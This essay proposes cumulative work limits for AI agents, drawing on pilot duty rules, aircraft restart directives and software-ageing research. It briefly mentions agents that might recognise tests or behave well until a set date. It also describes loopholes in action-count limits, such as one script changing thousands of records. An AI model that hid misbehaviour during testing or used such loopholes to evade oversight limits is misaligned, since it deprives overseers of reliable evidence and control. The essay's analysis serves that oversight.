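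Serious harm should also be rarer than ordinary failure, which makes its hazard rate harder to measure. METR estimates that measuring 99% time horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. It also expects that an agent needing half as many human interventions would fail in more complex ways, so each intervention would take more work. In that case, damage wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of failures.

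Harm can grow with time even when the hazard is constant, because an error that nobody notices can spread. Suppose an agent sends ten invoices an hour, and at hour 8 of the week it enters a wrong price that every later invoice uses. If somebody checks its work at hour 12, there are 40 wrong invoices, but if nobody checks until hour 168, there are 1,600.

More generally, suppose errors arise at a constant 0.001 per hour, and each costs *c* per hour until somebody finds it. If somebody checks every *T* hours and catches everything, the expected cost between two checks is

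∫ 0.001*c*(*T* − *s*) d*s* = 0.001*cT*²/2, from *s* = 0 to *s* = *T*.

The expected loss over a week is 14.1*c* with a single check at the end and 1.0*c* with a check every 12 hours. The formula is the same as for a rising hazard, even though the agent is just as reliable at hour 160 as at hour 1.

Restarting the agent every 12 hours wouldn't reduce this cost, because the wrong price would stay in the company's records. A person or program has to look for the error.

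Checks also miss errors. If a check every 12 hours catches only half of the errors present, an average error lasts 18 hours instead of 6, and the weekly loss settles at about 3.0*c*. Adding a thorough weekly check that catches every error lowers it to about 2.7*c*. This reduction of about a tenth is the same as from the weekly deep reset of a single agent, because missed errors build up just like wear that survives a restart.

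## What to count: compute, tasks or time without supervision

Anyone who wants a cumulative limit on agents has to decide what it should count. A count of running hours would treat an hour of reading log files the same as an hour of paying invoices. It would also leave out how long mistakes go unchecked. If an agent enters a wrong price early in the week, the error does damage until somebody looks at the agent's work, however often the agent restarts.

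The aviation rules suggest counting whatever causes the risk. The FAA dropped its proposed cap on all duty for this reason, and the US weekly limit counts other work only when a flight follows without a rest in between.

The FAA also limits flight time, which fits this principle less well. Airlines objected that flight duty was the real source of fatigue, so a second count was unnecessary. But keeping both counts, though each is rough, let the FAA set a looser limit on flight duty. The FAA replied that without the flight-time limits it would have to cut the flight duty limits drastically, because pilots could fly far more than 100 hours within their 190 hours of duty.

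For agents, the main candidates are the compute they use, the actions they take, and the time they work without supervision. A good measure would rise with the risk, be easy to track, and be hard to get around.

### Compute

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does. Companies can measure it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in operations (single steps of arithmetic). A chip that is twice as fast does twice as many operations in an hour, so a cap set in chip-hours would allow more computation with every new generation of hardware.

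Counting operations solves that problem, but a cap on operations allows smaller models to do more work. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token it writes. A model with 400 billion weights uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and one with 40 billion uses a tenth of that. If the smaller model can do the same job, it can do ten times as much work under the same cap, although there is no reason to think that each task is ten times safer.

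The best-known legal threshold in operations concerns training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An IBM researcher, Takayuki Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives the usual estimate of training compute as

*C* = 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 4 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold.

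This threshold is cumulative, but unlike a pilot's weekly limit, it adds up a model's training compute once and never drops old operations from the total. Crossing it gives the company extra duties, such as providing technical documentation, but doesn't stop anything.

The threshold also can't show how long an agent has been working. Suppose an agent with 400 billion weights writes 50 tokens a second for all 168 hours of a week. Not counting the operations needed to read text, it uses about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the EU threshold.

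A regulator could instead limit inference compute, the compute a model uses when it works. One of Osogami's four objections to this is that researchers know much less about how extra inference compute improves performance than about how extra training compute does. Another is that several people may run the same agent at once, perhaps without knowing about each other. If the agent searches for solutions partly at random, more copies make it more likely that one finds a dangerous loophole.

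The other two objections concern where the count begins and ends. An agent can store the results of one run for another agent to use later, so it is unclear which calculations belong to which run. An agent that keeps learning can also train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search, so that it then needs very little compute for sophisticated reasoning.

Not knowing how compute relates to performance in general matters less for a weekly limit than for a danger threshold. A company could still find that its own agent makes more mistakes after a certain amount of compute. The other objections are harder to answer, but they apply to most alternatives too. Copies of an agent can split up actions as easily as calculations, and an agent that reuses stored results may need fewer actions as well as less compute.

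Compute is easy to measure, and AI companies already meter customers' usage. But compute is only loosely related to harm, because an agent can use a lot of it on a hard proof and almost none on deleting a database.

### Osogami's limit on actions

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. The purpose is to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, so the argument doesn't depend on agents getting worse as they work. Osogami assumes that designers can exclude any action that is dangerous on its own, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A few of the remaining actions in a row are probably harmless, but nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of them are when a capable system has chosen them to achieve some goal.

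Earlier research on safe agents often judged an action by the state of the world in which the agent took it. Osogami considers this impractical for catastrophes, because nobody knows which features of the world to watch. An agent's own actions are much easier to record.

Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. Agents may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, from any normal starting point. For example, agents with an excellent record at 99 actions may take 100. An agent that hasn't finished after 100 actions can consult a person and continue under careful supervision. If 100 actions also prove very safe over a period of use, the limit rises to 101.

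The reasoning has a simple mathematical form. Let *g*(*z*) be the unknown risk score of a sequence *z*, which is acceptable if *g*(*z*) is zero or less. Let *d* be a measure of how much two sequences differ, and assume that their risk scores never differ by more than *d*. If a known sequence *z*₀ has a score of −*ε* or lower, then for any *z* within a distance *ε* of it,

*g*(*z*) ≤ *g*(*z*₀) + *d*(*z*, *z*₀) ≤ −*ε* + *ε* = 0.

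So anything close enough to a very safe sequence is at least acceptable. In Osogami's example, *d* is the difference in length and *ε* is 1.

With that choice of *d*, two sequences of the same length are at distance zero, so the assumption gives them identical risk scores. An agent that renames 100 files would be as risky as one that emails 100 customers' records to a stranger. Osogami doesn't believe this, and says that a longer sequence isn't always more dangerous.

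One way to repair the argument is to let *G*(*T*) be the risk of the worst sequence of *T* actions and assume that *G* rises by at most 1 with each extra action. But then the evidence has to cover the worst sequence. With only ten possible actions at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 actions, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. Even 3,000 independent test runs without a disaster would show, with 95% confidence, only that disasters happen in fewer than about one run in 1,000, which is far too weak a guarantee when the disaster is extinction. Osogami also warns that agents may recognise tests or behave well until a certain date, which makes a clean record even less reassuring.

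The size of each step also matters a great deal. Going from 100 actions to 1,000 one action at a time takes 900 rounds of evidence, or more than 17 years at one round a week. In a similar example about training compute, Osogami makes each step a factor of ten, from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁵. On that scale, agents could go from 100 actions to 1,000 in one step. Neither scale is mathematically better, so the regulator's choice between them would determine whether the rule is close to a ban or fairly permissive.

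### Filings, groups of agents and admitted gaps

Under one version of the proposal, developers or the companies deploying agents would file three things with a regulator. The first is the action space, or what the agent may do on its own. The second is the autonomy limit, or the longest sequence of actions the agent may take before a person intervenes, along with how the developer measures length. The third is evidence, such as tests and past performance, that shorter sequences have been safe. The regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent. An agent that controls physical devices would have a different limit from one that mainly produces text and images.

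Developers would write their own definitions, which seems to make cheating easy. Osogami replies that they must list every permitted action, and that an agent whose possible actions are too open-ended to check is not ready to be deployed. Taken literally, this would rule out many coding agents, because an agent that can run any command can do almost anything on its computer in one action. Osogami accepts that the proposal would slow the growth of agents' autonomy and says it is meant to.

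Starting with the action space has some legal support. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that organisations subject to duties such as data protection need technical restrictions that keep an AI from going beyond what they expect, as well as policies for reviewing its decisions.

Counting each agent's actions separately would miss what several agents do together. Osogami therefore replaces the sequence with an action graph, which links the actions of different agents when one agent uses another's results. A graph of *N* actions is acceptable if all graphs of *N* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. If a central program coordinates the agents, it can keep this count. Otherwise, the agents would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up working together by chance.

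Osogami also acknowledges leaving open which actions should count and how to make sure that an agent stops at its limit. One suggestion is to build the limit into the agent's goal, so that it either finishes in time or shuts itself down. Ordinary software that blocks any action past the limit seems safer, since it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Osogami concedes that malicious users could still find loopholes, and would rely on legal penalties for those users.

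The proposal is closer to a pilot's shift limit than to a weekly one, because it counts consecutive actions and the count restarts when a human intervenes. An agent could take 100 actions, consult somebody briefly, and take 100 more. Osogami assumes that each approved sequence leaves the world in a very safe state, so nothing harmful carries over to the next.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a different ceiling, on how much "agency" a system has. Regulators would measure agency and forbid the development or deployment of systems above a set level, much as they limit emissions. This would restrict which agents companies can build, but an agent below the ceiling could still run all year.

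### Which actions should count

Osogami suggests counting actions that affect the outside world, such as requests to other software or contact with people, and leaving out the tokens a model writes while it reasons. The choice of what to count makes a large difference. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorted 3,015 steps from 347 records of one agent system. The agent gathered information in 46.6% of the steps, changed something in 37.5%, planned in 12.6% and checked its work in 3.3%. With that mix, a limit of 1,000 changes would allow about 2,670 steps in total.

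If checks count toward the limit, an agent can get more done by checking less. That would be a bad incentive for a system in which only one step in thirty is a check. Exempting checks would help, although developers might then label other steps as checks.

The definition of a single action also matters. *RSIGame* (2026) gave each human and AI reviewer of a computer game 60 actions. A key press counted as one action however long the reviewer held the key, and watching and waiting did not count. This suited the researchers, who wanted to limit how much reviewers interacted with the game, not how long they waited. But under a similar rule, a coding agent could write a script that changes 10,000 records, and running it would count as one action.

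A regulator could count changed records instead of commands. That would close the loophole, but renaming 1,000 files would then count as much as making 1,000 payments. Giving payments more weight would be sensible but would make the limit harder to compare between companies.

### What review would stop the clock

Unsupervised run-time is the time an agent works without a person reviewing its work. It directly tracks how long an error can spread before anyone notices, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a review.

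One approach is to count how often the agent asks for permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent with low autonomy as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role they leave to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since even a capable agent can ask for approval before every step.

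Frequent approval can still mean very little supervision. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports a test of 1,500 tool calls on scripted software tasks. When the system asked for approval of every change, it produced 860 prompts and never took more than four steps between them. The researchers assumed that a person would spend five seconds on each prompt, or about 72 minutes in total. At a normal reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person can read about 21 words in five seconds.

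If each click stopped the clock on unsupervised time, this agent would count as closely supervised, even though its supervisor would barely have time to read the prompts. Requiring a single approval at the end of each task cut the number of prompts to 50. A supervisor who spent the same 72 minutes on those would have 86 seconds for each and could see the whole finished change. The agent would run longer between approvals but might be better supervised.

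A reasonable rule would stop counting time as unsupervised only when somebody has examined what the agent changed since the last review, while that person can still stop the agent or repair the damage. The agent's summary isn't enough, because it may leave out the mistake. A minimum time per change would catch people who click through the prompts, but not someone who leaves the window open and walks away. The operator could test for that by planting a few known errors and recording how many the reviewer finds.

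Unsupervised hours also differ in how much harm they allow. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a monitoring agent that can't alter official records, so it can run with little oversight at low risk. But time spent reading should count toward the limit if the agent then acts immediately on what it has read, because any misunderstanding will carry over into its actions. Office work counts toward a pilot's limit in the same way when the pilot flies straight afterwards.

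A reliable program can also do some of the checking, as Lean did in the Fermat project. In that kind of work, measuring unsupervised time overstates the risk.

### Anthropic's agents and the people who direct them

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that people can't keep up with their agents. By August, interactive agents, which employees direct, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The figure leaves out fleets that run entirely on their own, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 explains in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, so the full ratio is higher. Even if employees did nothing but review, they would have only ten minutes for each hour of interactive agents' work.

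In the same study, however, waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*. At that rate, a 60-hour session contains only 12 hours of work. A limit on elapsed time would mostly count waiting, during which the agent can't do any harm.

A waiting agent isn't necessarily well supervised. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the study's estimates of how long it would take to read everything an employee's agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so engineers and researchers can't be reading it all.

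Tests can check much of the code, so employees don't need to read every word. They still have to decide what to read, and their agents give them little help with that. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Employees increasingly build tools to monitor their agents or have one agent review another. The share of interactive sessions spent on such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%.

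Anthropic sells these agents and uses them unusually heavily, so other companies may have much lower ratios. Hochstein also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the company could let the agents wait longer and review their work more carefully.

### Duty limits for supervisors

If human attention is the scarce resource, duty limits may suit the supervisors better than the agents. Supervisors get tired, so the sleep experiments apply to them directly, without anyone first having to show that software suffers from something like fatigue.

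Air traffic controllers are a closer comparison than pilots, because they watch over several aircraft that other people fly. *Maximum hours*, section 65.47 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits US tower controllers to ten hours of work in a row. They also may not work more than ten hours in any 24-hour period unless they have had at least eight hours of rest by the end of those ten hours. Except in an emergency, they must have 24 consecutive hours off at least once every seven days.

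This section sets no weekly limit on hours, so it relies on the day off to limit cumulative fatigue. One ten-hour shift a day for six days makes 60 hours, the same as a pilot's weekly limit. But the section also allows ten-hour shifts separated by eight hours of rest, so a controller could work eight shifts, or 80 hours, between days off. Other US rules for controllers require longer rests.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires US nuclear plants to prevent fatigue from the length, frequency and order of successive shifts, using minimum breaks, days off and a cap on average hours. Some work of up to about 30 minutes during a break doesn't count as hours worked. That exemption could be a serious loophole for someone supervising agents, because three questions from an agent during the night might take ten minutes to answer and still ruin the person's sleep.

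In *Agentic Coding Needs an Air Traffic Control Shift Model*, software consultant Stephan Schwab (2026) proposes much stricter limits for risky work. Two people would review agents' output together for about two hours a day, without interruptions, and write notes for whoever takes over. High-risk changes would wait until the next session. Schwab bases this on personal experience and the aviation analogy, and gives no data on how many errors people miss after two hours.

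A weekly cap on supervision might rarely have any effect. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Most of them presumably do other work too, and by the FAA's reasoning a day of meetings should count toward the cap if the person then supervises agents that evening.

The more serious difficulty is that agents can keep running after their supervisor goes home. Airliners can't take off without pilots, so a limit on pilots' hours also limits flying. But a company could comply with a limit on supervisors' hours by supervising its agents less, which would make things worse. The limit would need a second rule that agents stop, or at least stop making important changes, when nobody is available to supervise them. It would also need a maximum number of agents per person, because even a well-rested engineer can't read 424 hours of output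 in a week.

### One agent's week in all three units

Suppose a coding agent is assigned to one engineer from 09:00 on Monday to 09:00 the next Monday. From Monday to Friday, its session is open for eight hours a day. The agent waits for 80% of that time and works for the rest, and the engineer reviews its changes as it makes them.

The agent also works alone for 12 hours on Tuesday night, 12 on Thursday night and 36 over the weekend. The engineer reads Tuesday night's changes carefully on Wednesday morning. On Friday morning, the engineer is in a hurry and approves Thursday night's changes without reading them. Nobody looks at the weekend's work until Monday.

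This example uses a model with 400 billion weights and an agent that, while working, writes 50 tokens a second and takes one action a minute. As in the records above, 37.5% of its actions change something. The table also shows what happens if the agent works twice as fast, or if a model a tenth the size does the same work at the original speed.

| Measure | As described | Twice as fast | Smaller model |
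|---|---|---|---|
| Time open, including waiting | 100 hours | 66 hours | 100 hours |
| Time working | 68 hours | 34 hours | 68 hours |
| Compute, in operations | 9.8 × 10¹⁸ | 9.8 × 10¹⁸ | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| All actions | 4,080 | 4,080 | 4,080 |
| Actions that change something | 1,530 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| Time working alone | 60 hours | 30 hours | 60 hours |
| Time working alone, still unread on Monday | 48 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |

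A 60-hour limit would forbid this week if it counted time open or time working, but would narrowly allow it if it counted time working unsupervised. A faster agent makes exactly the same changes but falls well within a limit on working hours or unsupervised hours. Using a smaller model cuts the compute by 90%, also without changing what the agent does. Only the action counts stay the same in all three columns.

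A limit of 1,000 consecutive actions, in Osogami's style, would stop the weekend run after 16 hours and 40 minutes, at 00:40 on Sunday. If the limit counted only changes, the run could finish, because it makes 810 of them.

A count of unread changes would instead still include Thursday night's 270 changes on Saturday morning, since nobody had read them, and the agent would reach 1,000 at about 16:30 on Sunday. This count would carry over from one run to the next and fall only when somebody read the changes, much as a pilot's sleep debt falls only with sleep. Restarting the agent or clicking "approve" would not reduce it.

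Keeping it low would also take a lot of time. Without that limit, the engineer would face 1,080 unread changes on Monday morning. Reading them at one minute each would take 18 hours, nearly as long as the average Claude Code user spends with the tool in a week.

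## What takes the place of rest

Pilots recover during their time off, but an idle agent's context, notes and unread changes stay as they were. A long pause can also do some harm. If a supplier raises its prices during the pause, the agent resumes work with the old prices in its notes.

A rolling window can reasonably drop a pilot's old hours after a week, because a week normally includes several nights of sleep. But a bad note in an agent's memory is just as bad a week later. If the count is supposed to track wear, an agent's hours should stay in it until somebody resets the agent or inspects its work. Aviation regulators already treat some machines this way.

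### Airliners that need regular restarts

Boeing found in laboratory tests that its 787 airliner could lose all its alternating-current (AC) power after being left on for 248 days. The FAA explained in the Federal Register of 1 May 2015 that a software counter in each generator control unit overflows (runs past the largest number it can hold) after 248 days, which sends the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had started up at the same time, all four would enter this mode together, even in flight, and the pilots could lose control of the aircraft.

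The FAA didn't describe the counter, but its design is easy to guess. A counter that ticks 100 times a second and overflows at 2³¹ would last

2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days.

The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's power at least every 120 days, which took about an hour of labour and cost $85. The margin was wide enough that an airline could forget one power-down, do the next on time and still reach only 240 days.

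The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this order with a repair, giving airlines 12 months from 20 November 2018 to install new software. An aircraft no longer needed the power-downs once all six of its generator control units had the new software. The labour cost $425 per aircraft, the same as five power-downs. Some aircraft also needed other updates, which could bring the total to $1,785, or the cost of about seven years of power-downs.

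Regulators have issued similar orders for other faults.

| Aircraft and year of first order | What could go wrong | After how long | Longest time between restarts | What ends the restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, 2015 | Loss of all AC power | 248 days | 120 days | New generator software |
| Boeing 787, 2016 | All three flight control modules reset at once | 22 days | 21 days | New flight control software |
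| Boeing 787, 2020 | The aircraft stops checking for out-of-date flight data | 51 days | Set in a Boeing bulletin | No repair available when the FAA issued the order |
| Airbus A350, 2017 | Some electronic systems lose contact with the aircraft's network | 149 hours | 149 hours | New software |

The margin between the limit and the fault varies a lot. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) left one day before a fault that could briefly stop the aircraft from responding to its pilots. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018) states no margin for the A350's 149-hour limit, although the fault had already caused problems in service. FlightGlobal reported the same limit for the Airbus A380.

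The A350's limit of 149 hours, a little over six days, is close in length to the pilots' weekly window, but it applies only to continuous power and resets with every restart. An airline could restart an A350 every six days and otherwise leave it on all year. The orders for both aircraft therefore set per-run limits. They don't need a cumulative limit as well, because a restart clears the whole fault.

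These limits also lapse when somebody repairs the fault, as FAA officials confirmed when new flight control software ended the 21-day restarts. Limits on pilots don't lapse, because people will always need sleep, but a limit on an agent could end once its fault is fixed. Suppose an operator restarts an agent every day because compaction sometimes drops its rules. Pinning the rules, which stopped the violations in Chen's tests, would be a good reason to end the restarts.

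Some restarts may still be worth keeping after a repair, because a broad reset can clear faults that nobody has found yet. The 2016 order let airlines restart either the whole 787 or only its three flight control modules. Restarting the whole aircraft every 21 days would presumably also have prevented the 51-day fault, more than three years before the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) dealt with it. Restarting only the modules would not have helped, because a narrow reset clears only the part it covers. Combined with the failure of a network switch, the 51-day fault could show both pilots a wrong airspeed or altitude. By March 2020, according to the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), no rule required airlines to restart the whole aircraft within 51 days.

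### Software ageing and planned restarts

A counter overflows at a known time, so a regulator can set an earlier limit. Most software degrades less predictably. A program with a memory leak, for example, keeps reserving memory without releasing it, until it slows down or crashes. Engineers call this kind of build-up software ageing. The most vivid example, according to Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, is the Patriot missile system, where accumulated errors led to a failure that killed people.

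The usual remedy dates from the 1990s. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from "a clean internal state". They recommended restarting a server when it is least busy. A long calculation can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, so it doesn't lose all its work. The paper describes the method's use at AT&T, including in a system that collected billing data.

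In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues combined checkpoints, which limit the work lost in a crash, with planned restarts, which make crashes less likely. But if an operator saves a checkpoint after an agent has made a mistake, restarting from it brings the mistake back.

Restarting a program too often wastes time, but waiting too long leads to crashes. Huang's team modelled this choice with four states. A program starts out healthy and after a while becomes degraded, meaning it might fail. Then it either crashes and needs repair, or the operator restarts it in time. Both repair and restart make it healthy again.

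Dohi and colleagues looked for the restart time with the lowest average cost. Let *τ* be how long the operator waits after the program becomes degraded, and *F*(*τ*) the chance that it crashes before then. If a crash costs *K* and a planned restart costs *c*, the average cost per hour is

[*K* *F*(*τ*) + *c*(1 − *F*(*τ*))] / (average time from one fresh start to the next).

Researchers have proved that waiting a set time before restarting a degraded program can be the best policy only if the failure rate rises while the program is degraded. If the rate is constant or falling, the best policy is either to restart the program as soon as it becomes degraded or never to restart it.

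The steadily rising hazard used earlier, *h* = *at*, gives a simpler version for an agent. Suppose a restart costs *c* and makes the agent as good as new, while each failure costs *K* but doesn't end the run. A run of *L* hours then costs *c* + *KaL*²/2, which is

*c*/*L* + *KaL*/2

per hour. Longer runs spread the cost of a restart over more hours but have more failures. The total is lowest at *L* = √(2*c*/(*Ka*)). If *a* is 0.0001, a restart costs $20 and a failure costs $1,000, the best length is 20 hours, at an average cost of $2 an hour. Runs of 10 or 40 hours would cost $2.50, so the operator doesn't need to get the length exactly right. But if a failure costs $100,000, the best length falls to two hours.

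If the failure rate were constant, restarts would only waste money. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* presents a model in which the failure rate settles at a constant level if the program doesn't leak resources, and rises as leaks accumulate. Restarts are therefore useful when they can clear something that is building up.

It can also be hard to tell when an agent has degraded. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems for agents over 50 to 200 sessions. With one system, the agent kept all its past conversations and searched them for relevant passages. As similar entries accumulated, it increasingly gave a value that belonged to the wrong person, such as someone else's budget, and it rarely said it didn't know. The researchers note that their instructions discouraged it from declining to answer, but an operator who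 saw only the replies could easily have missed the degradation.

Restarting on a fixed schedule avoids this difficulty because the operator doesn't have to notice anything. Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995) studied restarts of this kind in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*. The disadvantage is that some restarts will interrupt a program that is working well.

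### Ageing in the software around a model

The servers that run language models also age, though very slowly. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) ran the same small model on several kinds of server in six 36-hour tests. Memory use rose in every test, by 1.8 to 157 kilobytes an hour. Even the fastest leak would take up only about 110 megabytes in 30 days, and users would have noticed almost no change in speed. Because the leak rates differed greatly although the model was the same, the researchers attribute the leaks to the surrounding software.

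One of Cotroneo and Cukic's results suggests that quiet periods don't help. A basic server leaked about 31 kilobytes of memory an hour when it was overloaded, but 103 when it had few requests. They infer that this leak depends mainly on elapsed time, not on the number of requests. They ran each test only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A limit in clock hours would make sense in this case, but not for the declines in agents' performance that researchers have measured in tokens or steps. Restarting the server only frees its memory, though, and an agent that uses the server will still have the same notes and unfinished work.

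Programs written by language models can age as well. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) reports rising memory use in most combinations of application and programming language tested. Some human-written programs in the study showed similar or stronger trends, so the aging may have little to do with AI. An operator would have to restart these programs separately, because they keep running after the agent that wrote them has stopped.

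### Parts that wear out for good

Restarting a machine does not undo some kinds of wear. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0008* (2025) requires airlines to replace certain A350 flight control modules, whose solder weakens with use, before each module reaches 9,000 flight cycles or 50,000 flight hours, whichever comes first. A flight cycle is essentially one takeoff and landing, so an aircraft whose flights average less than about five and a half hours reaches the cycle limit first.

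This is a cumulative limit, but it has no rolling window. The count begins when an airline first installs the module on any aircraft, and it never falls, even if the module sits on a shelf for a year or moves to a newer aircraft.

An agent's memory file is similar in one way. Its errors can outlast any one agent, so a count of updates should follow the file rather than the agent. But people can correct a file or rebuild it from the original records, and the count could then return to zero. A permanent limit would make sense only for a file that nobody could check or rebuild.

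### The steps of an agent's reset

A full reset of an agent has at least five steps. The operator would normally take them in the order shown here.

| Step | What it costs | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all sub-agents | Their unfinished work | Results they have already passed on |
| Finish or reverse half-done changes | Time to find them and decide what to do | Sent emails, payments, anything that others have acted on |
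| Cancel credentials (passwords and access keys) | Issuing new ones; possible disruption to other software that uses them | Copies of data the agent has already sent elsewhere |
| Check, rebuild or delete memory files | Hours of reading, or the loss of useful lessons | Copies that other agents have made |
| Empty the context window | Time and tokens to explain the job again | Everything outside the context window |

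The order matters because each step can make a later one harder. Sub-agents that are still running can keep adding changes while the operator tries to sort out the old ones. An operator who cancels the credentials too early may have no way to reverse a half-done change. Emptying the context first would erase the agent's record of what it was doing. In an emergency, though, canceling the credentials first and cleaning up by hand would be better, because canceling them stops the damage soonest.

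Suppose an agent is copying 10,000 customer records to a new database and emailing each customer about the move. The operator resets it after 6,000. A fresh agent that starts from the beginning could create 6,000 duplicate records and send 6,000 people a second email. One that assumes the job is finished would leave 4,000 customers behind. The operator can avoid both mistakes by letting the agent finish before resetting it. Deleting the copied records and starting over would also prevent duplicate records, but the operator can't take back the emails already sent.

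Memory files are probably the hardest part, because deleting them all throws away what the agent has learned and keeping them all preserves the errors. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with the model GPT-6 Luna, an agent that kept its full records gave an outdated value for 54% of the facts that had changed. An agent that repeatedly condensed its memory did this for only 4%, but by the last session its memory had lost 97% of the facts tested.

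Replacing the model can also damage an agent's memory. After 30 of 50 sessions, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory. In the worst case, which began with Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of facts kept in a regularly condensed memory was 64 percentage points lower than without the replacement. Memories that stored the original conversations lost almost nothing. An operator who plans to upgrade the model during a reset would therefore be wise to keep the original records, even if the agent normally works from a summary.

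The researchers also test which part of a memory system is failing by asking the agent the same questions three times: with its own memory, with the relevant entries from that memory already selected, and with the relevant passages from the original records. If the agent succeeds only with the original records, its notes are at fault and need rebuilding. If it succeeds once the right entries are selected, the notes are fine and the search needs repair. If it fails even with the original passages, clearing its memory is unlikely to help.

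### Idle time for review

The main remaining use of idle time is to let people catch up with the agent's work. An agent limited to 60 hours a week is idle for the other 108, which would give people plenty of time to read what it has done, but the limit alone doesn't ensure that they will.

A fixed number of hours is also a poor match for the time that reading takes. The coding agent in the earlier example made 22.5 changes for every hour it worked. If a reviewer reads one change a minute, each hour of the agent's work needs 22.5 minutes of reading. More generally, the most an agent can work without leaving a growing backlog is

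agent hours per week = review hours per week × (changes read per hour / changes made per hour).

A reviewer with eight hours a week could keep up with about 21 hours of this agent's work. Reading 60 hours of its work would take 22.5 hours, so the pilots' limit would be right for this agent only by coincidence.

A limit on unread changes would adjust to the reviewer's pace. If the reviewer were quick, the agent would lose little time. If the reviewer were ill for a week, the agent would stay stopped, whereas under a 168-hour window it would start work again as its old hours dropped out of the count.

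A fixed pause does discourage careless approval. If the agent can restart as soon as somebody approves its work, a reviewer in a hurry has a reason to approve without reading, as the engineer in that example did on Friday morning. The reviewer gains nothing by rushing if the agent has to wait until Monday anyway. A pause also gives other people time to spot mistakes. A customer who receives a wrong invoice may complain the next day, before the agent has sent hundreds more.

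These benefits depend on the job. A night's delay might be worth it to check a batch of payments, but it would add little to work that a program can check completely. Pausing an agent that watches servers for break-ins could be dangerous unless something else takes over.

Huang and colleagues advise restarting a server when it is least busy, which is often at night. That works for a restart that only clears memory, but an agent's reset may also require somebody to read its notes and decide what to do with its unfinished changes, so it should happen while that person is at work.

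## Whose hours are added together

A limit on agents' hours or unread changes needs a rule for which hours or changes count toward the same total. Aviation barely has this problem because a pilot has one body and one licence, whereas an operator can turn one agent into a hundred within minutes.

### One pilot, several employers

In the eCFR, the cumulative limits cover "all flying by flightcrew members on behalf of any certificate holder", meaning any company that the FAA has certified to carry passengers or cargo commercially. They also cover flying for companies that manage aircraft shared by several owners. A pilot who works 38 hours of flight duty for one airline from Monday to Thursday therefore can't accept 24 more from another airline from Friday to Sunday, because the total of 62 hours would exceed the weekly limit of 60.

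Flying friends in a small plane on Sunday doesn't count toward a pilot's total, and neither does military flying. The rule's wording also seems to exclude paid flying for anyone else, such as a business with its own jet. ALPA raised this point with the FAA's lawyers, and the agency's *Calculation of Cumulative Flight Time Limitations Under 14 C.F.R. § 117.23(a)* (2014) addresses it.

Airlines objected to being held responsible for what pilots do on their days off. The FAA replied that flying causes the same fatigue whoever the employer is. That is hard to dispute, but the same reasoning would also apply to a Sunday flight with friends, and perhaps to a night job driving a taxi. Counting only work for certified companies is easier to enforce, because those companies keep duty records.

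The reply also leaves airlines with a practical problem, since one airline can't normally see another's schedules. It helps that the limit binds the pilot as well as the airline, because only the pilot was present for all the hours.

The FAA describes rest as a joint responsibility, in which the airline must give the pilot a real chance to sleep and the pilot must use it to sleep. A pilot who arrives without enough rest may not start work, whatever the reason, so the taxi driver could be well under 60 hours and still not be allowed to fly. The FAA had wanted airlines to check independently whether each pilot was fit to fly, but it dropped that requirement, so the rules depend heavily on pilots' honesty about their time off.

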